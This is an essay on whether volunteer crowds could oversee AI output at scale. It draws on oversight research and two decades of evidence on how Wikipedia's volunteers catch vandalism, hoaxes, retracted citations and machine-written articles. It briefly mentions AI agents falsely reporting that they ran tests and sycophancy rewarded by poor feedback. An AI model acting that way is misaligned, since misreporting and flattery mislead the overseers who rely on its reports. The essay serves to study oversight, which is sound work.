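# Can large volunteer crowds serve as scalable overseers of AI outputs?

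## What a crowd of reviewers would have to do

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. Most work in the field uses AI to help the human supervisor. Another proposal is to recruit a volunteer crowd, a large, open group of unpaid people who choose what to review. Such crowds already maintain Wikipedia, and they write and rate the Community Notes that appear under misleading posts on X. Nobody designed either system to supervise AI, and whether something similar could do so depends partly on facts about people and partly on fairly simple arithmetic.

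### Why expert checking falls behind

The word "scalable" can refer to two problems, volume and difficulty, and researchers do not always say which one they mean. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines both. Dario Amodei and co-authors wrote in 2016 about the volume problem, which is how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI. Samuel Bowman and co-authors wrote in 2022 about the difficulty problem, which is how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Google DeepMind researchers now often call the difficulty problem "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean covering a large number of inputs, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

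A crowd mainly helps when there are too many outputs for a few reviewers to check. It is much less clear that a crowd helps when the outputs are hard to understand, since a thousand people who cannot follow an argument may be no better at checking it than one.

Customers' traffic through Google's AI models reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. If only a tenth of this traffic is new output, a token is three-quarters of a word, and people read 250 words a minute, then reading all the new output from this one company's models would take nearly ten million people working without a break.

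Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of work will overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does. To look for signs of this in software, they examined code changes at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose 183%. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that got at least one formal human review stayed at around 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. On changes with traces of AI use, they fell to 36%. For accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, the share of changes with any human review dropped below 30%. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, and cleaner code might need fewer of them. Still, this is what we would expect if reviewers kept approving changes but read them less closely.

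Bodkin and colleagues also report that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from crowds assembled for other reasons.

### Volunteers and the alternatives

The most encouraging results about lay reviewers come from people who were paid. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They showed the headlines and opening lines to 1,128 Americans hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in full. The professionals' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three reached the same verdict on only 49% of the articles. The average rating of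 eight laypeople, balanced between the political parties and told who the publisher was, correlated with the professionals' ratings about as well as those ratings correlated with one another. When laypeople weren't told the publisher, it took twelve of them to do as well. The cost was about $0.90 per story, according to MIT News' *Study: Crowds can wise up to fake news* (2021).

This result may not extend to volunteer crowds, because the experimenters decided who rated what and could balance the groups by party, while volunteers choose for themselves. Jennifer Allen told MIT News that her team had not tested the method where anyone could opt in, and that platforms shouldn't assume other designs would do equally well. Her co-author David Rand worried more that nobody would take part than that zealots would swamp the system. Everyone benefits when someone catches a falsehood, but each person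 has little reason to do the checking.

Members of expert panels, by contrast, know the subject, but there are few of them, and they too have gaps when a task spans several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking narrow specialists for "complementary labels", which rule an answer out instead of picking the right one. Combining many of these with a few ordinary labels gives an estimate of how well an AI system performs on tasks that no single expert could mark. This lets a few experts cover more work, though somebody still has to find the specialists and assign the tasks.

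AI-assisted review is the serious alternative to a volunteer crowd. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists the main proposals, including AI critics, which point out flaws in an answer, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the human in a debate judges the arguments and not the underlying task. The evidence for debate is still mostly theoretical. In a test of plain fact-checking, Jain and colleagues had paid raters and an AI rater with a search engine judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the raters and 87.7% for the AI.

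So a crowd of ordinary competence may be worse than the automatic alternative, but it could still be useful if it makes different mistakes. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was 71.3% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That gain may not carry over to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments across several domains added only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on only 8.9% of the items, which is the most that any method of combining the two could gain.

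Someone also has to be accountable for the reviewing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate and train people. A volunteer crowd, almost by its nature, doesn't meet that definition. An employed reviewer who skips a dangerous output has neglected a duty, whereas volunteers have no such duty to neglect, even if ten thousand of them skip it.

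### Three jobs

"Reviewing AI output" could mean at least three things, and a crowd that is good at one of them may be useless for another.

A crowd might filter outputs, approving or blocking each one before its audience sees it. This is the most demanding job. A chatbot's reply appears within seconds, usually to one person in private, and an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as sending email or running code) may act faster than anyone can read. Volunteer filtering seems feasible only where a delay is tolerable and the output is public anyway.

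A crowd might instead correct outputs after they appear, by editing them, deleting them or attaching a warning. Late correction has some value, unlike late filtering, but it can't undo the harm an output has already done. Communications of the ACM's *Can Crowdsourcing Rescue the Social Marketplace of Ideas?* contrasts crowds that work together on a shared text, where opponents have to agree on one wording, with crowds that only rate each other's contributions. When crowds only rate, hostile camps can keep voting each other down indefinitely.

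The remaining job is to supply ratings for training. In the usual method, people compare a system's answers, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts which answers people prefer, and they then tune the system to score well on it. The crowd needs to read only a small fraction of the output because the reward model generalizes from its ratings to the rest, but this also spreads the crowd's mistakes. Ratings record whether reviewers like an output, which can differ from whether it is true. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good. One result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

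### Six tests

Whether a particular crowd can do a particular job depends on the answers to six questions. Two are about quantity. The detection rate is the share of errors or harmful outputs that reviewers catch in the outputs they look at. Coverage is the share of all outputs that receive enough review for a verdict. Supporters of crowds tend to cite the detection rate and critics tend to cite coverage, which makes their arguments unproductive.

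Speed is the time between an output appearing and the crowd reaching a verdict. A day may be fast enough for a rating that goes into next month's training run, but far too slow for a rumour that spreads in an hour.

The crowd would also have to resist coordinated manipulation, in which several accounts act together to change its decisions while appearing to act separately. Allen and colleagues point out that systems where anyone can flag anything are vulnerable because an organised group can flood them with false reports. Inviting raters at random largely removes this danger, since attackers would need many invitations, but it also gives up much of what defines a volunteer crowd.

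A crowd has endurance if volunteers keep showing up. This matters more for AI output than for most things people have reviewed for free, because human fatigue doesn't limit how fast the supply grows.

The last test is independence, the degree to which reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to one another and not influenced by the system under review. It is the hardest of the six to observe from outside, and the calculations below depend heavily on it.

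### What the numbers allow

Suppose a reviewer who looks at a faulty output notices the fault with probability p, and n reviewers look at it independently. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one therefore catches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the best case for crowds, 20 reviewers who each miss nine faults in ten (p = 0.1, n = 20) together catch about 88% of faults.

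If only 5% of outputs get those twenty reviewers, the crowd catches 0.05 × 0.88, or about 4.4%, of all errors, assuming errors are spread evenly across outputs. Volunteers would prevent more harm than this figure suggests if they were drawn to widely read or suspicious-looking outputs, but they might not if they reviewed whatever interested them.

Reviewing every output once takes the same amount of work as reviewing 5% of the outputs twenty times each, but it would catch 10% of the errors, more than twice as many. However, a single reviewer's flag is weak evidence. If reviewers also wrongly flag a sound output 2% of the time, and twenty people review each output, about a third of the sound outputs would get at least one false flag. Somebody then has to decide which flags to believe, so most real crowds require several people to agree before anything happens.

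Low coverage matters less if the aim is to learn whether a system often goes wrong rather than to catch every error. Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to plan audits of research teams. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A crowd could likewise raise an alarm by reading a tiny random sample, but volunteers who choose what to read don't produce a random sample.

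The formula also assumes that every error can be detected from what reviewers see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors from outputs alone. For example, an agent might report that it ran a test when it had not, and reviewers could discover this only from its logs. If 30% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, a crowd of any size can catch at most 70%.

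Measuring reviewers individually would not reveal that they all miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer still catches 10% of all errors, as before, but 30% of errors are invisible to everyone. Each reviewer must then catch one in seven of the visible errors. Twenty such reviewers catch about 67% of all errors, rather than the 88% in the optimistic calculation, and a thousand catch 70%.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

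A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 is relevant when reviewers have to agree on a verdict. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

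Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely when each voter is right less than half the time. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time. This could happen with AI output, because a fluent falsehood may well fool most readers.

Independence is the assumption that usually fails, and a secret ballot does not secure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate may still err together because they have read the same misleading report or learned the same wrong method. Suppose that on 80% of questions the voters are each right 70% of the time, and that the other 20% are trick questions on which they are right only 20% of the time. Their average accuracy is 60%, as before. A majority vote among eleven of them is right about 74% of the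 time, which looks harmless. But a very large crowd levels off at 80%, because it is almost sure to be wrong on every trick question.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this costs, using AI judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and their errors correlated at 0.39. The nine were worth 2.2 votes. However many similar judges one added, the total could never pass 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never have been.

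Kohli estimates that human panels on the same tasks are roughly twice as independent, with ten people equivalent to four to six independent votes. This favours human crowds, but the estimate probably overstates their independence. The test used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share counted as correct.

This problem was smaller in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, because more careful raters had settled the answers beforehand. If five raters who are each right 75.1% of the time erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so the crowd missed most of the improvement that Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent raters.

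The system under review can itself be the common cause. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 paid annotators labelled texts, some of whom could see a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the experimenters used those labels to grade the model, its score on some labels rose by up to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

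Reviewers may also introduce AI influence themselves by consulting a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats paid workers who hand their rating tasks to a language model as a growing threat to crowdsourced data. Volunteers have no financial incentive to cut corners, but they have access to the same chatbots and less time. If they all consult the same one, thousands of reviews could provide little more information than a single review.

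Some kinds of AI help seem to do less damage. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations it had gathered. Sending the AI's least confident cases to raters who had this more limited help gave the best overall accuracy in the study, 91.3%. But this help stopped working as the raters gained practice.

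## How well Wikipedia's volunteers catch human mistakes

Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, has relied on volunteers to correct its text since 2001. It has more than 66 million articles, viewed about 508 million times a day, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026). Volunteers mostly correct text after publication, so an error stays visible to readers until somebody finds it. Researchers have studied these volunteers for two decades, mostly on human-written text, which makes their work a useful baseline for what open review can do.

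### The comparison with Britannica

The best-known study of Wikipedia's accuracy appeared in the journal Nature in December 2005. Nature sent specialists 50 pairs of entries on a wide range of scientific subjects, taken from the websites of Wikipedia and the Encyclopædia Britannica. Each specialist reviewed one pair for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, without knowing which entry came from which encyclopedia. In the 42 usable reviews, Nature's news staff counted 162 such problems in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Only eight, four in each encyclopedia, were serious problems such as misinterpretations of important concepts. The worst entries were on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, in which a historian of science found 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica.

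Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its article. Some of the complaints were about the texts Nature had sent to reviewers. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. The text on the aldol reaction joined passages from two articles with wording that Britannica attributed to Nature's editors. Other texts came from yearbooks or an encyclopedia for students. Britannica also objected that Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims and had counted trivial and serious errors alike. It pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more errors on Nature's own figures, although Nature's article had described Wikipedia as coming "close".

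Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. It replied that it had set out to compare the two websites, including Britannica's yearbooks, and had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths comparable. The reviewers didn't know the source of each article, so they had no reason to be harsher on one encyclopedia than on the other. Nature added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points the reviewers raised.

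Hiding the source protects against favouritism, but not against every distortion. Suppose the reviewers wrongly reported 50 errors in each encyclopedia. The true totals would then be 112 for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica, so Wikipedia would have had about a half more errors than Britannica instead of a third more. Hiding the source also wouldn't help if Nature cut Britannica's articles more often than Wikipedia's, and Nature did not say how often it cut each. Even if Britannica was right about every point it disputed, and all of Wikipedia's reported errors were real, Wikipedia had at most about 2.6 times as many errors as Britannica. So its science entries were probably worse than Britannica's in 2005, but not several times worse.

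Later studies have covered other subjects, often on a small scale. *Ranking of Wikipedia articles in search engines revisited* (2011) reports that a 2007 evaluation of health information reached a similar result to Nature's, but that several other studies found Wikipedia less reliable than comparable works in matters of form. The philosopher Magnus describes a 2007 check of the entries on seven famous philosophers, which found significant omissions but no outright errors. He also ran a small blind comparison with Britannica. One respondent told him that the entry on bioethics "doesn't exactly have errors. It's just bizarre".

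Magnus thinks we should expect this unevenness because unrelated articles attract different contributors. If so, a site-wide average is a poor guide to any one article. It may also be a poor guide to other language editions, since most of the research concerns the English one. A small edition can fail badly, as the Croatian one did when a group of its own administrators took control of it.

AI has recently made much larger checks possible. Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, describes a conference paper that introduced CLAIRE, a system that uses a language model to look for claims on English Wikipedia that conflict with other claims there. At least 3.3% of the encyclopedia's facts, or about 80 million, were inconsistent in this way. This is not quite an error rate, because only one of two contradictory statements has to be false, and the figure leaves out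 false statements that nothing else on the site contradicts.

According to the headline of an opinion piece in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles. This is compatible with Nature's result, although it sounds worse. If errors were scattered at random at Nature's rate of 3.9 per article, about 98% of articles would contain at least one.

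### Why accuracy is not a detection rate

None of these figures measures how well volunteers catch new mistakes, because the number of errors in an article depends on how many errors contributors add as well as how many reviewers remove. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) made the related point that earlier studies had assessed entries at one moment, although entries keep changing.

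If an article's error count is roughly stable, it equals the rate at which new errors arrive multiplied by the average time each one lasts. An article with four errors could have authors who add one error a year, each lasting four years, or authors who add four a day, each lasting a day. Nature's reviewers would have counted four errors in both cases, although the volunteers' reviewing would be very poor in the first and fairly good in the second.

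Much of Wikipedia's accuracy may come from careful writing. The Signpost's *Vandalism study* (2007) describes University of Minnesota research that credited contributors each time someone viewed an article containing their words. The most active 10% of editors received 86% of the credit, although the researchers left unregistered users out of parts of the analysis. If experienced people write most of what others read, the text could be fairly accurate even with little review. A crowd checking AI output would not have this advantage, because it would not be writing the text.

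### Filters, bots and patrols

Wikipedia has several layers of review, and nearly all of them are triggered by an edit. Automated filters compare an edit with known patterns of abuse before the site saves it, and they can warn the author or block the change. Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, undo changes that look like deliberate damage, or vandalism. Volunteers on "recent changes patrol" check a running list of the latest edits. Registered users can also keep a watchlist of articles and see when someone changes them. doc.surf's *Vandalism on Wikipedia* lists these methods and notes that the site keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can restore the last good one. Repairing damage therefore takes about as little effort as causing it.

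New articles go through a separate patrol, in which trusted editors mark each one as legitimate or flag it as suspicious. Every article also has a talk page where editors argue about what it should contain. Talk pages help settle disputes but do little to correct errors that nobody has questioned.

Bots do a surprisingly large part of the work. ClueBot NG, one of the most active anti-vandalism bots on English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments. Without the bot, damaging edits took almost twice as long to undo. At first, a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was undone, but other reviewers eventually caught up.

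So a single program accounted for roughly half the speed of what looked like a volunteer crowd. Volunteers could do the bot's work, but much more slowly, and many of them also used software. Geiger distinguishes unassisted people from "cyborgs", who review edits with special tools. An outage also tests only the kind of damage that a program could recognise, so it doesn't show how much volunteers add on subtler errors, where one would hope people are most useful.

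The whole system corrects crude damage very quickly. The Signpost (2009) reported a study in which the median time to correct vandalism was four minutes, compared with six minutes in a similar study two years earlier. Patrollers removed most blatant vandalism within seconds, and readers found the rest more slowly.

Some vandalism may last much longer than the median, though. *User:Colonel Chaos/study* (2007), a small survey by one Wikipedia editor, looked at vandalism of "featured articles", which the community has vetted as its best. Excluding childish vandalism, serious damage lasted ten hours on average. This is weak evidence, but it makes sense that serious damage would last longer. A volunteer who patrols recent changes wrote in the magazine Input that most vandalism is "blatantly obvious and painfully unfunny". Anyone can recognise an obscenity in an article about Portugal, but to recognise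 a wrong date, a patroller has to know Portuguese history or look it up while more edits keep arriving.

### Planted falsehoods

The most direct way to measure detection is to insert false statements and see what happens to them. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early test by Alexander Halavais, a professor who planted false claims, including one that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Halavais expected the obscure ones to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours.

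This perfect score may be misleading. Anyone can look up the other edits made from an account or internet address, so an editor who catches one false claim can find others from the same source without noticing each one independently. If Halavais planted his claims from one account, an editor who happened to catch one could have found them all.

Magnus tried to reduce this effect in a larger test in November and December 2007. *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists 36 false claims that he put into articles about philosophers and their works. For example, he wrote that Ludwig Wittgenstein had paid fines for using strychnine on squirrels, and that the Vienna Circle had invented a card game resembling bridge. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of the claims (42%) and marked three more as needing a citation. The other half got no response. Anderson (2008), summarising the results in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*,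 gives a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for articles that were not high-profile.

Even in this test, some removals were not independent. Three editors each removed three claims, apparently by following one author from article to article. Excluding the six claims they probably found this way, the removal rate was 30% (9 of 30).

Sixteen of the 18 responses came within the first nine hours. Over the next 39 hours, editors dealt with only two of the 20 remaining claims. It seems that claims missed by the people watching new edits had to wait for a knowledgeable or suspicious reader, and that few such readers came.

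One of the missed claims was that David Hume had wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol. Nearly 52 hours after Magnus added it, a vandal filled part of the article with sexually explicit nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism immediately, and two minutes later marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation. An attentive editor could apparently recognize the claim as doubtful within minutes, but none did so until unrelated vandalism brought one to the page.

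Magnus's 42% therefore depends on both how many of the 36 claims volunteers looked at and what share of those they recognised and removed. If they looked at all 36, they caught 42% of what they saw. If they looked at only half, they caught 83%. More reviewers would help in the second case but might do little in the first.

In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment and found "surprisingly similar results", even though the site and its community had changed. He acknowledges that the original method was crude. It tested only 36 claims, so the underlying removal rate in 2007 could plausibly have been anywhere from about 27% to 58%, and the comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline. The similar results are still some evidence that fifteen years of better tools did not solve the problem.

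### Hoaxes that got past the patrol

An article about something that doesn't exist should be easier to catch than a single false sentence about Hume. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that editors of English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Editors who patrol new articles checked 80% of them within an hour of creation and 95% within a day.

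Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check, which in practice means during it. That share rose to only 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month, and about 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of surviving at least another month and an 18% chance of surviving at least another year.

The 90% figure covers only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, so it isn't a detection rate for all hoaxes. If there were another 2,000 that nobody had found, the share caught within an hour would fall to about 82%. At least a few were still undetected when Kumar and colleagues ran a hoax-detection program over Wikipedia's history. The program flagged an article about a popcorn entrepreneur that had been up for almost seven years, and an editor then confirmed it was a hoax.

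Volunteers also mistakenly flagged 960 genuine articles as hoaxes and later cleared them, about one for every 22 hoaxes they deleted. That is a fairly low rate of false alarms, though Kumar and colleagues worry that wrongly deleting an article may discourage its author from contributing again.

Most surviving hoaxes did little harm because hardly anybody read them. The median hoax that lasted at least a week got three views a day. Hoaxes with more daily traffic tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. In all, 375 hoaxes got more than 1,000 views and 24 got more than 10,000. An elaborate article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, received Wikipedia's "good article" status and kept it for about five years.

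So plausible errors last only partly because few people read the articles that contain them. Thousands of people may read a false article without suspecting anything.

Kumar and colleagues showed paid raters pairs of articles, one a hoax and one genuine, and asked which was the hoax. All 64 hoaxes had been long-lived and widely read, and the raters weren't allowed to search the web. They chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If raters guessed whenever they didn't recognise the hoax, they recognised only about a third of the hoaxes. These hoaxes were unusually good, so patrollers with a search engine would presumably do better on ordinary ones.

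The raters tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in these pairs. They treated signs of effort as evidence that an article was genuine. That may have been reasonable when length and tidy formatting took an author hours of work, but a language model can produce both in seconds, which is one reason AI-written articles are difficult for Wikipedia's patrols.

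The hoax-detecting program got 86% of the same pairs right. It could use information outside the text that the raters lacked, such as the author's earlier edits and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed. When Kumar and colleagues restricted the program to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, about the same as guessing.

### Errors that arrive without an edit

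Some statements become unreliable after reviewers have accepted them. When a journal retracts a paper, every Wikipedia article that cites it has a new problem, but because nobody has edited those articles, nothing appears in the list of recent changes or on anyone's watchlist.

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Haohan Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia's citations with a database of retractions and found 1,181 citations to retracted papers. According to Retraction Watch, editors had added just over half of these before the retraction and a fifth afterwards without warning readers. Just over a quarter explicitly noted the retraction. For citations that predated the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, compared with four minutes for vandalism.

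This delay is striking because the correction takes no expertise. The journal has already judged the paper, so a volunteer only has to learn of the decision and add a note or remove the citation. The median delay was 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven years in the life sciences, so readers looking up a medical question may be among the worst served.

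Professional scholars can also be slow to correct mistakes. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes "Dr. O. Uplavici", a fictitious author whom scholars cited for about 50 years, until Clifford Dobell uncovered the mistake in 1938. Laura Kurek, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how volunteers maintain Wikipedia articles, told Retraction Watch that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right", though she considered a median delay of nearly four years substantial.

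Shi and colleagues found that editors were slower to correct citations to papers that academics had cited often, perhaps because such papers look authoritative and are harder to challenge. Editors were faster when RetractionBot, a program that checks Wikipedia's citations against the database, had flagged the paper. This finding is only a correlation, but it fits the Hume case, where an editor needed only a reason to open the article. Shi thinks it is unrealistic to expect volunteers to keep checking every citation themselves and recommends that they rely on tools like the bot.

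## Wikipedia's editors and machine-written text

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Wikipedia's volunteers have had to review AI output as well as human writing. Sage Ross, a veteran editor, said at a panel that volunteers had long judged how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. He said this no longer works because chatbots write plausible text about anything. Ross is the technology chief of Wiki Education, which brings university classes to Wikipedia and describes the panel in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

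### The first drafts and the cleanup project

Wikipedia's editors began an organised response in December 2023, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with the volunteer Ellia Lebleu. Several editors on Wikipedia's Discord chat server had noticed that some odd articles shared stock phrases such as "stands as a testament", and a few had a section explaining why the subject was important. The editors formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to deal with what they called "unsourced, poorly-written AI-generated content", according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*.

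The project's guide, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, sets out the work step by step. A volunteer searches Wikipedia for a phrase typical of machine-written text, looks in the page's history for the edit that added it, and drops the case if the edit is from before 2023. If the text looks machine-written, the volunteer removes citations to sources that don't exist, and any text that relied on them, then checks that the article accurately summarises the remaining sources. Volunteers often discover that earlier editors had repeatedly corrected errors in such text without realising why it contained so many.

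The last step, checking whether the sources support the text, takes the longest. The news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes a passage about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, that cited real German and French sources. Neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different creature.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated content. The study used two AI detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, each set to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022, which were assumed to be human-written. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%) and Binoculars flagged 96, with 45 flagged by both. The estimate is GPTZero's percentage minus one percentage point for false alarms.

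This estimate is probably too low, because it allows for false alarms but not for AI-written articles that the tools missed. If each tool wrongly flagged about 29 articles, GPTZero correctly flagged about 127 and Binoculars about 67. The 45 that both flagged are almost certainly AI-written, since the tools had no false alarms in common on the older articles. GPTZero therefore caught about two-thirds of the AI-written articles that Binoculars caught. If it caught the same share of all AI-written articles, there were about 190, or 6.5% of new articles. The true number would be higher still if both tools tend to miss the same articles.

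Detectors of machine-written text may well perform poorly when people use AI for only part of the work. *WETBench* (2025) tested detectors on Wikipedia editing tasks that are more realistic than asking a chatbot for a whole article, and every type performed poorly.

About one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the Wikipedia estimate, which is two years older and covers only new articles.

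### Signs of AI writing and the speedy-deletion rule

In August 2025 the volunteers compiled what they had learned into a Wikipedia guide to signs of AI writing, which is advice rather than policy. Much of the guide describes how AI tends to replace specific facts with general praise, so that "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". Other signs include sentences that end with a claim about the subject's significance, and vague references to what "experts" think.

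The volunteers who maintain the guide ask editors not to just remove these signs. An editor who deletes the flowery phrases but leaves the unsupported claims makes the article harder to identify as AI-written but no more accurate.

Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, which is a lot of effort for a page that its author may not have read. During the debate over a faster procedure, one reviewer of new articles described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. In August 2025 editors adopted a speedy-deletion rule, G15, which lets an administrator delete certain pages without discussion. The rule covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have generated and that editors can assume nobody gave a reasonable human review, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*.

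G15 accepts only fairly objective signs of this:

- text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or "Up to my last training update", both examples from Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*;
- citations to works that don't exist or make no sense in context, such as beetle research in a computer science article;
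- abnormal technical markup of a kind that chatbots leave behind, which 林 lists in an account of the rule as it stood in October 2026.

Editors must first rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link. Neither a single bad citation nor a high score from an AI detector is enough to justify deletion. The page's creator can contest the deletion before or after it happens.

All of these signs show that nobody proofread the page, so anyone who takes a minute to remove them can get past the rule. A reviewer can recognise most of them without knowing anything about the subject.

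### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education has the best evidence on how accurate the less obvious AI text is. In the summer of 2025 it used Pangram, a commercial detector, to screen all 3,078 articles that its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, all created after ChatGPT's launch, according to Wiki Education's January 2026 report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

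The staff had expected invented sources, but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning they contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant-looking sources, but the sources did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

Such a sentence may still be true, but the citation doesn't support it, so the reader can't tell. Wiki Education didn't report a similar check of unflagged articles, and students cited sources carelessly before there were chatbots, so we don't know how much worse the flagged articles were than ordinary student work. It would be surprising, though, if most students had got nearly every citation wrong.

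If these articles are typical, G15's test for invented citations would catch about one in fourteen AI-written articles and miss most of those with unsupported claims.

The problem seems to persist in chatbots newer than those of 2025. At the September 2026 panel, Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia, said he could always find some unverifiable claim in his students' flagged text. His observation is weaker evidence than the 2025 check, since finding one unsupported claim in an article shows much less than finding that two-thirds of articles failed.

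### Minutes to write, hours to check

Lebleu said that volunteers become suspicious when, for example, five articles of several thousand words each are submitted within five minutes. Suppose that each article has 20 citations and that it takes five minutes to find a source and read the relevant passage. Checking all five articles would take more than eight hours, about a hundred times as long as it took to submit them. It could take much longer if some sources are books the reviewer has to borrow.

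Paying reviewers doesn't solve this problem. In *WikiAnnotate*, Ross offers experienced editors $21 to assess five articles, which he expects to take 30 to 60 minutes. That is at most 12 minutes per article, or 36 seconds per citation if an article has 20. An editor could form a good overall opinion of an article in that time, but could not read all its sources. Software can't yet make up for this. The Wikimedia Foundation's tool for rating articles measures features like length, headings and citations, and according to Ross it can't distinguish an excellent article from an AI imitation of one.

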